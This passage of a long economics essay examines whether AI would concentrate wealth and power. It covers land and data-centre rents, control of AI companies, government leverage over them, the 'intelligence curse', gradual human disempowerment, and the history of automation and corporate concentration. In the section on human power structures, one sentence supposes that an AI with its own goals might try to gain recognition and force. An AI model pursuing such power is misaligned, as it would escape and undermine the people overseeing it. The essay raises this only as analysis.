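Average house prices then rose 3.3-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2012. Construction costs rose only 1.5-fold, and Knoll and colleagues calculate that land prices rose 7.5-fold. They treat a house as half land and half building, so the rise in house prices is the product of the square roots of the two increases (2.74 × 1.22 is about 3.3). Land then accounts for 84% of the rise, or between 76% and 92% if its share of a house's value is between a quarter and three quarters. They had to infer most of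 the land prices this way, but the results closely match recorded prices in the four countries where they could check.

Land didn't become scarce everywhere, even after 1950. German house prices have risen only 0.4% a year since 1870, and Japanese prices fell during the last two decades of the data.

The rise also shows up in national income. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, responded to the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that capital's share of income was rising because the rich kept accumulating wealth. Rognlie separated housing from other capital in the G7 countries and subtracted depreciation. He found that housing's contribution grew from about 3% of private income in 1950 to nearly 10% by 2010, while the contribution of other capital fell and then only partly recovered.

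| Share of private income, after depreciation | Housing, 1950s | Housing, 2000s | Other capital, 1950s | Other capital, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3% | 8.2% | 22.0% | 19.4% |
| France | 3.6% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 18.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 7.3% | 27.2% | 23.4% |

Rognlie attributes this to the scarcity of housing. When housing gets more expensive, people cut back by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so they spend more on it in total. Computers spread through offices and factories during the second half of this period, but over the whole period, homeowners and landlords were the owners whose share of income grew.

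Economists disagree about what the housing figure means. Much of it is imputed rent, which statisticians add to national income as if homeowners paid rent to themselves. Rognlie concedes that part of this is a return to homeowners' own work on their houses. In comments published with Rognlie's paper, DeLong asked how far to trust these figures, and how much of the rise came from residents blocking new building near them. The growth theorist Robert Solow would have left housing out when estimating how easily capital replaces labour, because people often buy houses as a store of value. That is a good reason to exclude housing from those estimates, but the income from housing still went to property owners.

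Housing takes about a third of US household spending, including utilities and furniture, and real estate is about 14% of US GDP, including imputed rent. In *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, Hirano and Toda (2024) report that property makes up over half of household wealth in major countries. They argue that land can become overvalued, priced above what its future rents justify, even as it matters less for production. Higher land prices make landowners richer, but only higher rents increase land's share of GDP.

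### Moving away and building more

AI could reduce demand for housing in expensive cities. Suppose an office job in a big city pays $30,000 a year more than the worker could earn in a small town. The worker will pay up to $30,000 a year more in rent to live near the job. If AI takes over the job, the worker no longer has that reason to pay the premium, and the city's rents would depend more on its climate, restaurants and social life. Property owners in pleasant places could gain, while those near office districts could lose.

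Technology could also increase the supply of usable land. DeLong points out that railways and iron steamships exposed European farms to competition from distant ones, and the value of European farmland crashed. Trams and cars probably did something similar for building land, which may be why its price stayed flat for so long. If driverless cars made people willing to commute for an hour instead of half an hour at the same speed, a city could spread over four times the area.

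Cheaper construction helps buyers only if enough plots are available. Suppose land makes up half the price of a $400,000 house, and robots halve the cost of the building. Where land is plentiful, the house now costs $300,000. But if planning rules fix the number of plots and buyers still bid $400,000, the price stays the same and the land's share rises from $200,000 to $300,000.

American housing has recently looked more like the second case. AlterNet's *Economist Paul Krugman says Trump 'telling the truth' on this issue* reports that Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko found that prices have risen fast without much extra building, even in cities that used to build freely. Builders have instead used less land per home. Of new homes built for sale, 48% were on lots smaller than a fifth of an acre in 2005 and 64% in 2025, according to NAHB (2026), the US home builders' association.

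National figures show no sign yet that AI is making house lots more expensive. NAHB's *Lot Values Trend Higher in 2024* (2025) puts the median lot value at $60,000 in 2024, below the inflation-adjusted peak of about $67,000 in 2005–06. Values have since fallen slightly, the first decline since 2019.

### Land with a power line

Data centres have sharply raised land prices where companies want to build them. Amazon paid $700 million for about 189 acres, or $3.7 million an acre, in counties where land typically sold for $94,000 to $125,000 an acre (Pro Builder, *How Data Centers Are Impacting Housing Supply*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, 96 landowners sold about 1,700 acres to the data centre developer QTS for $586 million, and each received between about $1 million and more than $35 million (*Ninety-six landowners in Salem Township, Pennsylvania sold about 1,700 acres*, 2026).

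The original owners of land don't always get the gain. CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices* reports that Amazon paid $700 million for a site, nearly 14 times what it had cost to assemble in 2021 and 2022. The sellers in those years received about $51 million in total, and middlemen received the rest.

Buyers of data centre land are paying mainly for access to electricity. Altus Group, a property data firm, compared 80 sales and found that the power a utility had committed to supply was the strongest influence on price. The price of land with access to power rose 51% in the main US markets over the past year, according to CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026). Prices in Thailand's best industrial estates have also risen more than 50%, and plots with guaranteed power have become rare there, according to the business news site bangkokbiznews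 (2026).

Whether such a premium lasts depends on the kind of scarcity. In one of Song's simulations, the quantity of computing equipment is fixed but better technology keeps making it more productive, and the rent it earns falls almost to zero. In another, output has a hard limit and the rent survives. A grid connection resembles the second case as long as data centres would use more electricity than utilities can deliver. New power lines or much more efficient chips would end the premium.

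Owners of existing power stations have also gained. PJM, which runs the grid for Virginia, Pennsylvania and all or part of eleven other states, pays power stations to be available when it needs them. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27. A station that counts as 1,000 megawatts would receive about $120 million a year instead of $11 million, for the same equipment. Data centres are one cause of the increase, along with changes to PJM's rules and the closure of old plants. Households pay part of the bill. *Virginia data centers electrify debate over who's responsible for rising utility costs* describes regulators moving more of the grid's costs onto data centres.

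Landowners still receive only a small part of the money spent on AI. Excluding chips, the site accounts for 7% of the cost of a new data centre and power infrastructure for 21%, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Even if 7% of the roughly $740 billion that the four largest cloud companies plan to invest this year were spent on land, landowners worldwide would get $52 billion, or 0.17% of US GDP.

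AI companies can also buy scarce assets. Alphabet agreed in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power projects and data centre sites. Companies this rich could plausibly own most of the best-connected sites, which would protect them from landlords demanding better terms once a data centre is built, and make it more difficult for rivals to enter. Buying a large share of all land and housing would be much harder. American homes are worth nearly $50 trillion, so a company valued at $1.5 trillion could buy only about 3% of them even if it spent its entire value.

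### Whether AI is crowding out housing

Data centres compete directly with housing in a few places. In Virginia, a developer paid $31 million for a tract with permission for 250 homes, or $124,000 for each home that could have been built there (GlobeSt (2026)). NAHB's *Servers Over Shelter* reports that data centres took 20% to 30% of the land developed in two Virginia counties near Washington between 2013 and 2021, and that the state's audit commission thought some of it would otherwise have become housing. NAHB represents home builders and so has an interest in this finding, but the commission does not.

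Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that borrowing for data centres has pushed up long-term interest rates, and that this is holding back investment in housing, offices and factories across the country. Large technology companies used to pay for investment from their own earnings, but in the third quarter of 2025 they spent more than they earned from operations for the first time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026).

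Higher interest rates hurt housing more than AI because houses last longer. The yearly cost of an asset is roughly the interest on its price plus the value it loses that year. A chip that lasts four years loses 25% of its price a year, so if the interest rate rises from 6% to 7%, its yearly cost goes from 31% of its price to 32%, an increase of about 3%. A house that lasts fifty years loses 2% a year, so the same rise takes its yearly cost from 8% to 9%, an increase of 12.5%.

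Krugman's main evidence is that business investment outside technology has fallen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while technology investment has risen. Both rose in the 1990s boom, and he attributes that mostly to money from abroad. The timing fits his account, but the fall may have other causes. The Federal Reserve had already raised rates sharply in 2022, many offices stood empty after the pandemic, and factory building was falling from a subsidised peak. AI borrowing has probably made housing finance more expensive, though nobody yet knows by how much.

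If Krugman is right, the AI boom could raise existing landowners' income while lowering the price of their land. Less building means higher rents later, but higher interest rates reduce what land is worth. If nobody expects the rent to grow, a plot that earns $10,000 a year is worth $200,000 at an interest rate of 5% and about $167,000 at 6%.

### Who would receive the rents

Rognlie noted in 2015 that housing has "relatively broad ownership", and it is still more broadly owned than company shares. The table gives approximate 2024 figures from the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth.

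| US households, ranked by wealth | Share of real estate | Share of company shares |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 14% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 31% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 44% | 12% |
| Poorest half | 11% | 1% |

If AI produced an extra $1 trillion a year and it went to property owners in these proportions, the richest tenth would get $450 billion and the poorest half $110 billion. If it went to shareholders, the richest tenth would get $870 billion and the poorest half $10 billion. Ownership of the AI suppliers is probably even more concentrated, because founders, employees and early investors hold so much of it.

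Most homeowners would gain less than these figures suggest. A family that lives in its own house receives the higher rent only on paper, and has to sell and move somewhere cheaper to spend the gain. Ownership mainly protects the family from paying more. About a third of American households rent and have no such protection. In Ricardo's city, a tenant who loses a job to AI has to compete for housing with people who own shares in AI companies.

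Redistributing land could therefore help, but in Song's model the effect depends on who owns what else. Suppose one person has 80% of all other purchasing power, another has 80% of the land, and each splits their spending equally between land and other things that aren't automated. Each then gets half of the land's use. Dividing the land equally would raise the first person's share of its use to 65%, because land was the second person's only large asset. In the United States, where the rich own more of both, spreading land ownership would make access to land more equal.

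Renters could also benefit without owning land if governments collected some of the gains. Su (2026), in *Data Centers Are Reshaping Communities. Can Their Revenues Support Housing Affordability?*, suggests that places with data centres use the revenue from them to make housing more affordable. This would not help tenants in cities with expensive land but no data centres.

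## Whether human power structures would persist

Landowners can collect rent only because courts uphold their titles and police will evict a tenant who stops paying. Shareholders, tax collectors and licensed plumbers rely on the same courts and police. The last premise of the concentration argument is that whatever AI suppliers can't do or own is too weak to matter. Whether this is true depends partly on whether these arrangements would last once people were no longer the best at most kinds of work.

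Five arrangements matter most:

- States make laws and back them with police, courts and armies.
- Property law settles who may use, sell or rent out a thing, and company law lets a firm own things and sign contracts as if it were a person.
- Shareholders elect a company's board, which appoints and dismisses the people who run it.
- Professional licences reserve some work for people who have passed exams and answer to a regulator.
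- Personal networks and status decide, less formally, whose calls people return and whose lead they follow.

People can hold power without being the ablest. A title deed only records who owns a house. The owner controls the house because neighbours, banks and the land registry treat it as theirs, and because an officer will remove anyone who occupies it without permission. An AI cleverer than the owner would still need other people's recognition, or force, to take control of it. This reasoning assumes that AI does what its owners tell it to do. An AI with its own goals might try to gain both recognition and force.

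### A king, an heir and a doctor

Kings have often ruled over ministers cleverer than themselves, but they keep their power only while armed men obey them. In 1890 Kaiser Wilhelm II, aged 31, dismissed Otto von Bismarck, who had run Prussian and then German policy for 28 years. Bismarck was much the abler politician, but the army and the civil service took their orders from the Kaiser. Japan's emperors, by contrast, kept their throne for nearly seven centuries while shoguns, who commanded the warriors, governed the country for most of that time.

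An heir to a company is in a similar position. Suppose the heir owns 60% of a firm that makes $50 million a year, and new managers, human or AI, raise the profit to $80 million. The heir's share rises from $30 million to $48 million, even if the heir learns nothing about the business. If the managers refuse to pay it out, the heir can replace them, and a court will enforce the decision. But the heir doesn't know what to ask for, and managers who understand the firm far better can choose which options the heir sees. An heir who always accepts their recommendation still receives the income, but the managers are making the decisions.

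Software can shrink the task that a doctor's licence protects. Suppose the law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis. A doctor who now sees 20 patients a day could approve 120 diagnoses in eight hours if software did the examinations and each approval took four minutes. The licence would still be worth having, but the same patients would need only a sixth as many doctors. The profession would have fewer members to defend the rule, and the software's owner would have more money to lobby against it.

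Under current law, software can't hold the licence or the shares. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be human, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. But a company is already a legal person, so an AI with no rights of its own could direct a great deal of property if the company's owners let it make the decisions.

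*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how companies might come to run without employees. Firms first stop hiring junior staff, then automate upwards through management, until some boards find that the firm does best with no employees. People still own the shares and sit on the board, but almost everyone else is outside the firm. So boards, shares and governments could all survive while ordinary people lost their influence over them.

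### Who controls an AI company

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how far the law can separate control of a company from a financial stake in it. According to an October article in Fortune, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they could do without losing that vote.

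Other shareholders have almost no say. If ordinary shares have one vote each, a pension fund with 5% of them would have about 2.5% of the vote on most matters. Even someone who bought every share on the market couldn't outvote the founders or choose most of the board.

Anthropic's founders evidently expect company law to go on working, because their special share has no force unless staff and courts accept the result of a vote. That is some evidence that human power structures would persist. But the founders' control also weakens the hope that wide share ownership would spread power. If millions of people held Anthropic stock through their pensions, they would share in its profits but have no control over what it did. The founders' control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can change if the company amends its rules.

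Formal control can also fail when staff refuse to accept it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without its researchers. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, though engineers still direct and review the work. A threat to quit is probably less effective than it was in 2023, and it will be even less effective if AI takes over the reviewing.

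### What a government can make an AI company do

Governments have a good deal of leverage over AI suppliers. Data centres need permits and grid connections, and suppliers can't move them abroad to escape the police. Suppliers also depend on courts to enforce their contracts, and their executives are subject to the laws of the countries where they live.

The US government appears to have used some of this leverage in 2026, mostly in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the Trump administration then asked them to pause the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the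 agency also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated with it. The NSA has since disputed that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The companies partly cooperated. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly reported them, and consulted the government about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they restricted access to the research. *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes new safeguards on their commercial and internal models. But the joint statement did not announce a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had stopped.

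Firms that had found a possible route into much of the world's encrypted traffic took the discovery to the government, which is fairly good evidence that states still outrank AI companies. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. However, the government learned of the weaknesses from the companies, and the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models, so few officials could tell if a company kept such a discovery to itself.

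Voters had no say in any of this because it stayed secret for months. VandeHei likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Secrecy made sense while the weaknesses could help an attacker, but people can't vote on rules they don't know about. Carvalho expects AI companies and the security agencies to merge into a public-private complex, and secret cooperation like this could be an early step towards it. But here the government was slowing the companies down, while Carvalho expects it to remove obstacles for them.

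### When the powerful no longer need workers

Carvalho has a darker argument that doesn't depend on how many companies sell AI. European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. They also supported public schools and healthcare because they needed capable workers. Carvalho thinks AI and robots could remove both motives. The argument needs four premises:

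1. Elites shared power mainly because they needed other people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
2. Machines will meet nearly all of those needs.
3. Surveillance and automated force will make revolt hopeless.
4. Nothing else, such as moral commitment or rivalry within the elite, will make the powerful go on sharing.

Carvalho acknowledges a rival explanation for why elites shared power, that they were competing with each other. A party that is losing elections can gain by giving the vote to people who will support it, even if those people could never have revolted. AI wouldn't remove that motive while elections still decided who governed.

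Carvalho contrasts the new elite with feudal lords to show how much could change. A lord lived off his peasants, but because he needed them, along with a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, custom bound him to protect them. A rich family with a car factory could convert it to make robots, have the robots grow its food and run its house, and withdraw from everyone else. The family would buy and sell so little that the state would have few transactions to tax.

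The self-sufficient household is the least convincing part of this scenario. Robots need chips, and making chips takes TSMC, ASML and thousands of smaller suppliers, so the family would have to keep trading with other owners and would want courts to settle their disputes. Governments can also tax visible property, and a walled estate full of robots is easy to find. England taxed hearths from 1662 and windows from 1696, long before it could measure incomes. So property law would probably survive among the rich, even if they did not need anyone else.

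Carvalho's premise about force is stronger. A ruler needs enough people to carry out orders, so soldiers and police can block those orders if enough of them refuse. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 guards and needs 6,000 of them to obey in order to hold the capital. In the table, each machine does the work of one guard and always obeys.

| Guards replaced by machines | Human guards left | Human guards who must obey | Share who could refuse without effect |
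|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 100% |

If machines replaced human guards, the guards' power to refuse orders would pass to whoever controls the machines. Drago and Laine think this could make coups easier or harder. A plotter would need fewer people to cooperate, but the government could write the machines' permissions into code, which would be harder to subvert than an officer's loyalty.

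There is some evidence that AI already makes protest harder. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial recognition technology, which helped quell it. But the cameras helped human police, so the research doesn't show that a ruler could manage without police.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine start from a similar idea about incentives. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Suppose schooling costs a state $150,000 per child and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $600,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $180,000, so the schooling pays for itself. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $200,000, the state gets back only $60,000. Parents might want human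 teachers as much as ever, but the state would lose its financial reason to pay them.

Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists see in countries rich in oil or minerals. A government funded by oil doesn't need taxpayers, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Their best evidence is a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

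Neither ruler needed taxpayers, so these two countries show that the curse is real in some places and avoidable in others. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, which led some autocrats to buy off their people with public services. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with advanced AI could spot nearly every serious threat early, and that a ruler who has bought people off can always go back to repression.

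Their other examples are weaker. The Democratic Republic of Congo has $24 trillion of minerals, but they are still in the ground, so they can't have freed its government from needing taxes. By Drago and Laine's figures, Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining and Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. Dependence on a resource therefore can't explain why Norway's national fund holds more than $300,000 for every citizen while nearly three quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day.

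Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success with oil to its institutions, because it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service and little corruption decades before it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This ought to reassure today's rich democracies, but Drago and Laine are still worried because oil runs out and never replaced a country's officials and soldiers, whereas AI might replace both.

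Early warning signs would appear in the government's finances. In 2024, individual income tax and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on pay, brought in about $4.1 trillion of the US government's $4.9 trillion. If AI halved those taxes, corporate tax would have to rise from about $0.5 trillion to nearly $2.6 trillion to fill the gap. A few companies might then provide a large share of federal revenue. Carvalho expects them to accept higher taxes in return for influence over how the government spends the money. Other countries would find it harder to tax American suppliers, which could move profits to a tax haven by charging their foreign subsidiaries for the use of intellectual property.

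Drago and Laine expect today's distribution of ownership to become fixed, rather than property rights to collapse. Investors now pay very high prices to back talented founders because money can't easily buy talent. Once AI can do the founders' work, anyone with capital could buy as much skill as they need, and poor but gifted people would lose their main way to get ahead. Personal connections would then matter for generations, and a family might owe its position to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. Drago and Laine think politics may be one of the routes that stay open longest, because most people want a human in office and politicians write the rules.

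### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that most people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second safeguard is easier to overlook, since no society has ever lacked it. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Losing influence in one area then weakens it in others, for example when companies that have replaced their staff use the profits to lobby against limits on automation.

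Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI even if nobody wants that. Suppose two firms sell the same product for $100, and each unit costs them $95. One lets AI make its purchasing and pricing decisions and cuts its cost to $88. It can now charge $92, and the other firm would lose $3 on every sale at that price. The other firm's owners can't afford to keep humans in charge of these decisions, even if they prefer human judgement.

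Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. Legislators would take advice from AI and vote on bills it had drafted, and AI officials would carry them out. A citizen who wanted to challenge a decision might need another AI to understand it. People could still get richer. If the economy grew tenfold and people directed only a fifth of it, they would direct twice as much as they do now. Kulveit and colleagues call this smaller share of a larger economy relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

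Under present law, human owners could order any of these businesses to stop, so the argument needs a reason why they wouldn't. Fear of competitors is a good explanation for a single firm but a poor one for a government, which can require every firm in the country to keep human managers so that none can undercut the rest. A government would hesitate mainly because of foreign rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues expect geopolitical competition to push states towards AI. The argument is therefore much weaker if the main AI powers can agree on limits.

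Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this treat people as onlookers, because they include the feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out the feedback that would slow it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. The people whose work is at risk now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

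Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent troops against the Luddites. The writers did better because studios couldn't make new programmes for long without scripts, but Carvalho expects that dependence to disappear. Resistance is likely, but it may work best early on, while companies still depend on workers.

Jedlička's point about expectations is more useful. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Power that depends on people recognizing it is vulnerable in the same way. A court order works partly because people expect others to obey it, so a widespread belief that AI companies had escaped the law could weaken the courts before the companies could actually defy them. But alarm about the companies' power might also bring out voters in time to prevent this.

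Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment would be global and permanent, while Jedlička expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrain AI companies if it chooses. Such restraint would not necessarily benefit Chinese citizens, because the party would also control the companies' surveillance tools.

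### Whether ordinary people would keep a say

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that people lose influence as soon as they stop being economically useful. The US government paid out about $1.5 trillion in Social Security benefits in 2024, some 5% of GDP, mostly to retired people. They rarely strike and no army needs them, but they vote, and politicians seldom dare to cut their benefits. However, no country has yet tried to protect people by votes alone. Pensioners also have the support of younger workers, who fund the payments, and the police who would have to face angry pensioners have parents of their own.

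People can also be comfortable without having a say. The three oil states all kept their existing form of government as oil money came in, but the results were very different.

| Country | Who kept power | Living standards | Ordinary people's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Elected governments | Among the highest in the world | Elections decide who governs |
| Oman | Sultan Qaboos, until his death in 2020 | Rose quickly | Little |
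| Equatorial Guinea | President Obiang, since 1979 | Most people remain poor | Almost none |

People who received a basic income from an AI company or an unelected government would be in the position of Omanis. They might live well for decades, but they would have no way to object if the payments shrank, so Drago and Laine aren't satisfied by the reply that AI will make everyone rich. They would rather give people their own AI that adds to their skills, so that people keep some economic power.

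Carvalho proposes three changes: competition law that limits a company's control over the economy as well as the harm it does to consumers, separate AI systems for other rich democracies, and a legislature in which a lottery fills some of the seats. A lottery makes it harder for companies to buy influence because the legislators it selects have no campaigns to fund. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful and think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

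Any such reform would be easier to pass while companies still need staff and governments still need taxpayers, just as Norway's democracy was easier to build before it found oil. The reformers who took on America's nineteenth-century monopolies had the support of voters whose labour the economy needed. Legislators chosen by lottery would also need expert advice, and if the only good advice came from a few suppliers' AI models, those suppliers would regain much of the influence the lottery took away.

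## What past automation did to industries, firms and ownership

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, so economists can check parts of the concentration argument against history. Earlier automation is a good guide to how much people spend on things that become cheap and a fair guide to how large firms grow, but it may be a poor guide to the effects of a machine that can do most kinds of work.

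### Farming, cloth and telephone calls

Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and under 2% by 2000, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Tractors, fertiliser and better seeds let the remaining farmers grow far more food, but people who already had enough to eat didn't buy much more of it. Farming's share of GDP fell from 7.7% in 1930 to 0.7% in 2002, even though food was as essential as ever.

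The companies that sold the machines didn't take over the farms. A 1902 merger gave International Harvester about 85% of the US market for harvesting machines. Ford later entered the tractor market with the cheap Fordson and had about three quarters of sales by 1923. Harvester responded with a better tractor and regained the lead within a few years. Farmers still depend on their suppliers in some ways. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it forced farmers to use its dealers for repairs and so to pay more. If true, this would be a mild form of hold-up.

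Employment in the cotton industry rose before it fell. The economist James Bessen found that machines cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98% during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers in the United States quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. With that cut, mills had to sell fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers. Sales grew that much because most people in the early 1800s owned few clothes and bought more as soon as they could afford to. Once people had plenty of clothes, lower prices no longer raised sales much, and employment fell. Imports later eliminated many of the remaining jobs.

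The table uses invented numbers to show how one product can go through both stages.

| Price of a yard | Yards a household buys in a year | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $10 |
| $5 | 4 | $20 |
| $1 | 30 | $30 |
| $0.20 | 50 | $10 |
| $0.05 | 60 | $3 |

If wages don't change and labour makes up the whole price, employment rises and falls with spending. AI is still at the stage where spending grows as the price falls. In the cotton industry that stage lasted for decades, and nobody could have predicted the later decline from the early sales figures.

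Telephone operators are the best-studied case of workers who lost a whole occupation to a machine. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a board, and in 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. AT&T ran most of the country's telephone network, and between 1920 and 1940 it converted more than half of that network to dial telephones and mechanical switches, one city at a time. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got its switches in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't get them until March 1939.

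Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to measure the effects of switching. They compared nearly 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched. To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's census records ten years apart, using family trees from a genealogy website because many of the women had married and changed their names.

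Women who were already operators did badly. Ten years later they were 8 percentage points (about a third) less likely to be operators than women who had held the same job in cities without the switches. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those with jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less. An official survey at the time followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found other work, and the other 27 had done neither.

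Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have jobs as before. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, and most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of significantly lower wages for these younger women, though the wage data are thin. Imas told Patel that the economy reabsorbed the operators at lower salaries, which is true of the women who lost their jobs.

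AT&T took nearly a century to automate even the single task of connecting telephone calls. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* explains that almost everything else the company did had grown up around its operators, and that the switches paid for themselves only in larger markets. Today's firms, most of which use AI lightly, may be in a similar position.

### A century of larger firms

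American business has been growing more concentrated for at least a hundred years. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann digitised tax statistics on US corporations from 1918 to 2018 for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024). The largest 1% of corporations owned 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60% in 1959, when the sales data begin, to 80% in 2018.

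| Sector | Largest 1%'s share of assets, 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Shops and wholesalers | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Construction | 42% | 43% | 63% |
| Farming | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Farming automated more thoroughly than almost any other sector and is the least concentrated in the table, so automation doesn't concentrate an industry by itself. Fixed costs are a better explanation. According to BFI's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a University of Chicago summary of an earlier draft, industries became more concentrated as fixed costs became more important. The industries that concentrated most also grew faster than others.

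The largest 1% of US corporations is a big group, which grew from about 4,600 companies in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010 as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. Kwon and colleagues checked that this growth wasn't driving their result by measuring the largest 1% against the largest 10%, and found the same upward trend. In manufacturing, the hundred largest firms raised their share of assets from about 20% in 1909 to over 50% in the 1970s. But studies of only the twenty or so largest companies tend to find a weaker trend.

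*Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found the same trend in ten other rich countries. In those with sales data, the largest 1% of firms made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. But the largest 1% by number of employees have employed about half of all workers throughout. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms are more willing to pay the upfront cost of automation, so they grow by adding machines instead of people. Retail is an exception, because its large firms' share of employment rose about as much as their share of sales. If AI agents can do office work, services and retail could start to follow manufacturing.

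The 1,000 largest American companies take in about half of all company revenue, an average of 0.05% each. Revenue is highly concentrated, but this is still far from an economy held by a handful of companies.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) connects the growth of large firms to a fall in workers' share of income. In its model, a firm's labour share equals α ÷ m, where m is the firm's markup (its price divided by the cost of producing one more unit) and α is the share workers would get if the firm sold at that cost. If α is 0.66, a small firm with a markup of 1.1 pays workers 60% of its value added, and a large firm with a markup of 1.32 pays them 50%. If each firm has half the industry's value added, workers get 55% of the total. If customers move to the large firm until it has 90%, workers get 51%, although each firm still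 pays them the same share.

Autor and colleagues tested this on US census data for six sectors between 1982 and 2012. Sales became more concentrated in all six, and the labour share fell furthest in the industries that concentrated most. The direct link is modest, though. In manufacturing, when an industry's four largest firms gained 10 points of market share, its labour share fell by about 1.5 points more than in other industries. The four largest gained only about 6 points on average over the thirty years, which would account for about 0.9 of the 13 points by which manufacturing's labour share fell. Autor and colleagues rely more on their finding that most of the fall came from business moving towards firms with low labour shares, which can happen without the top four gaining much.

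These superstar firms were also becoming more specialised. The largest firm in an average industry operated in 13 other industries in 1982 and in fewer than 9 by 2012. Autor and colleagues treat Amazon, which has become dominant in several industries, as an exception. AI would have to reverse this trend to produce Carvalho's black hole, which requires firms to spread across industries.

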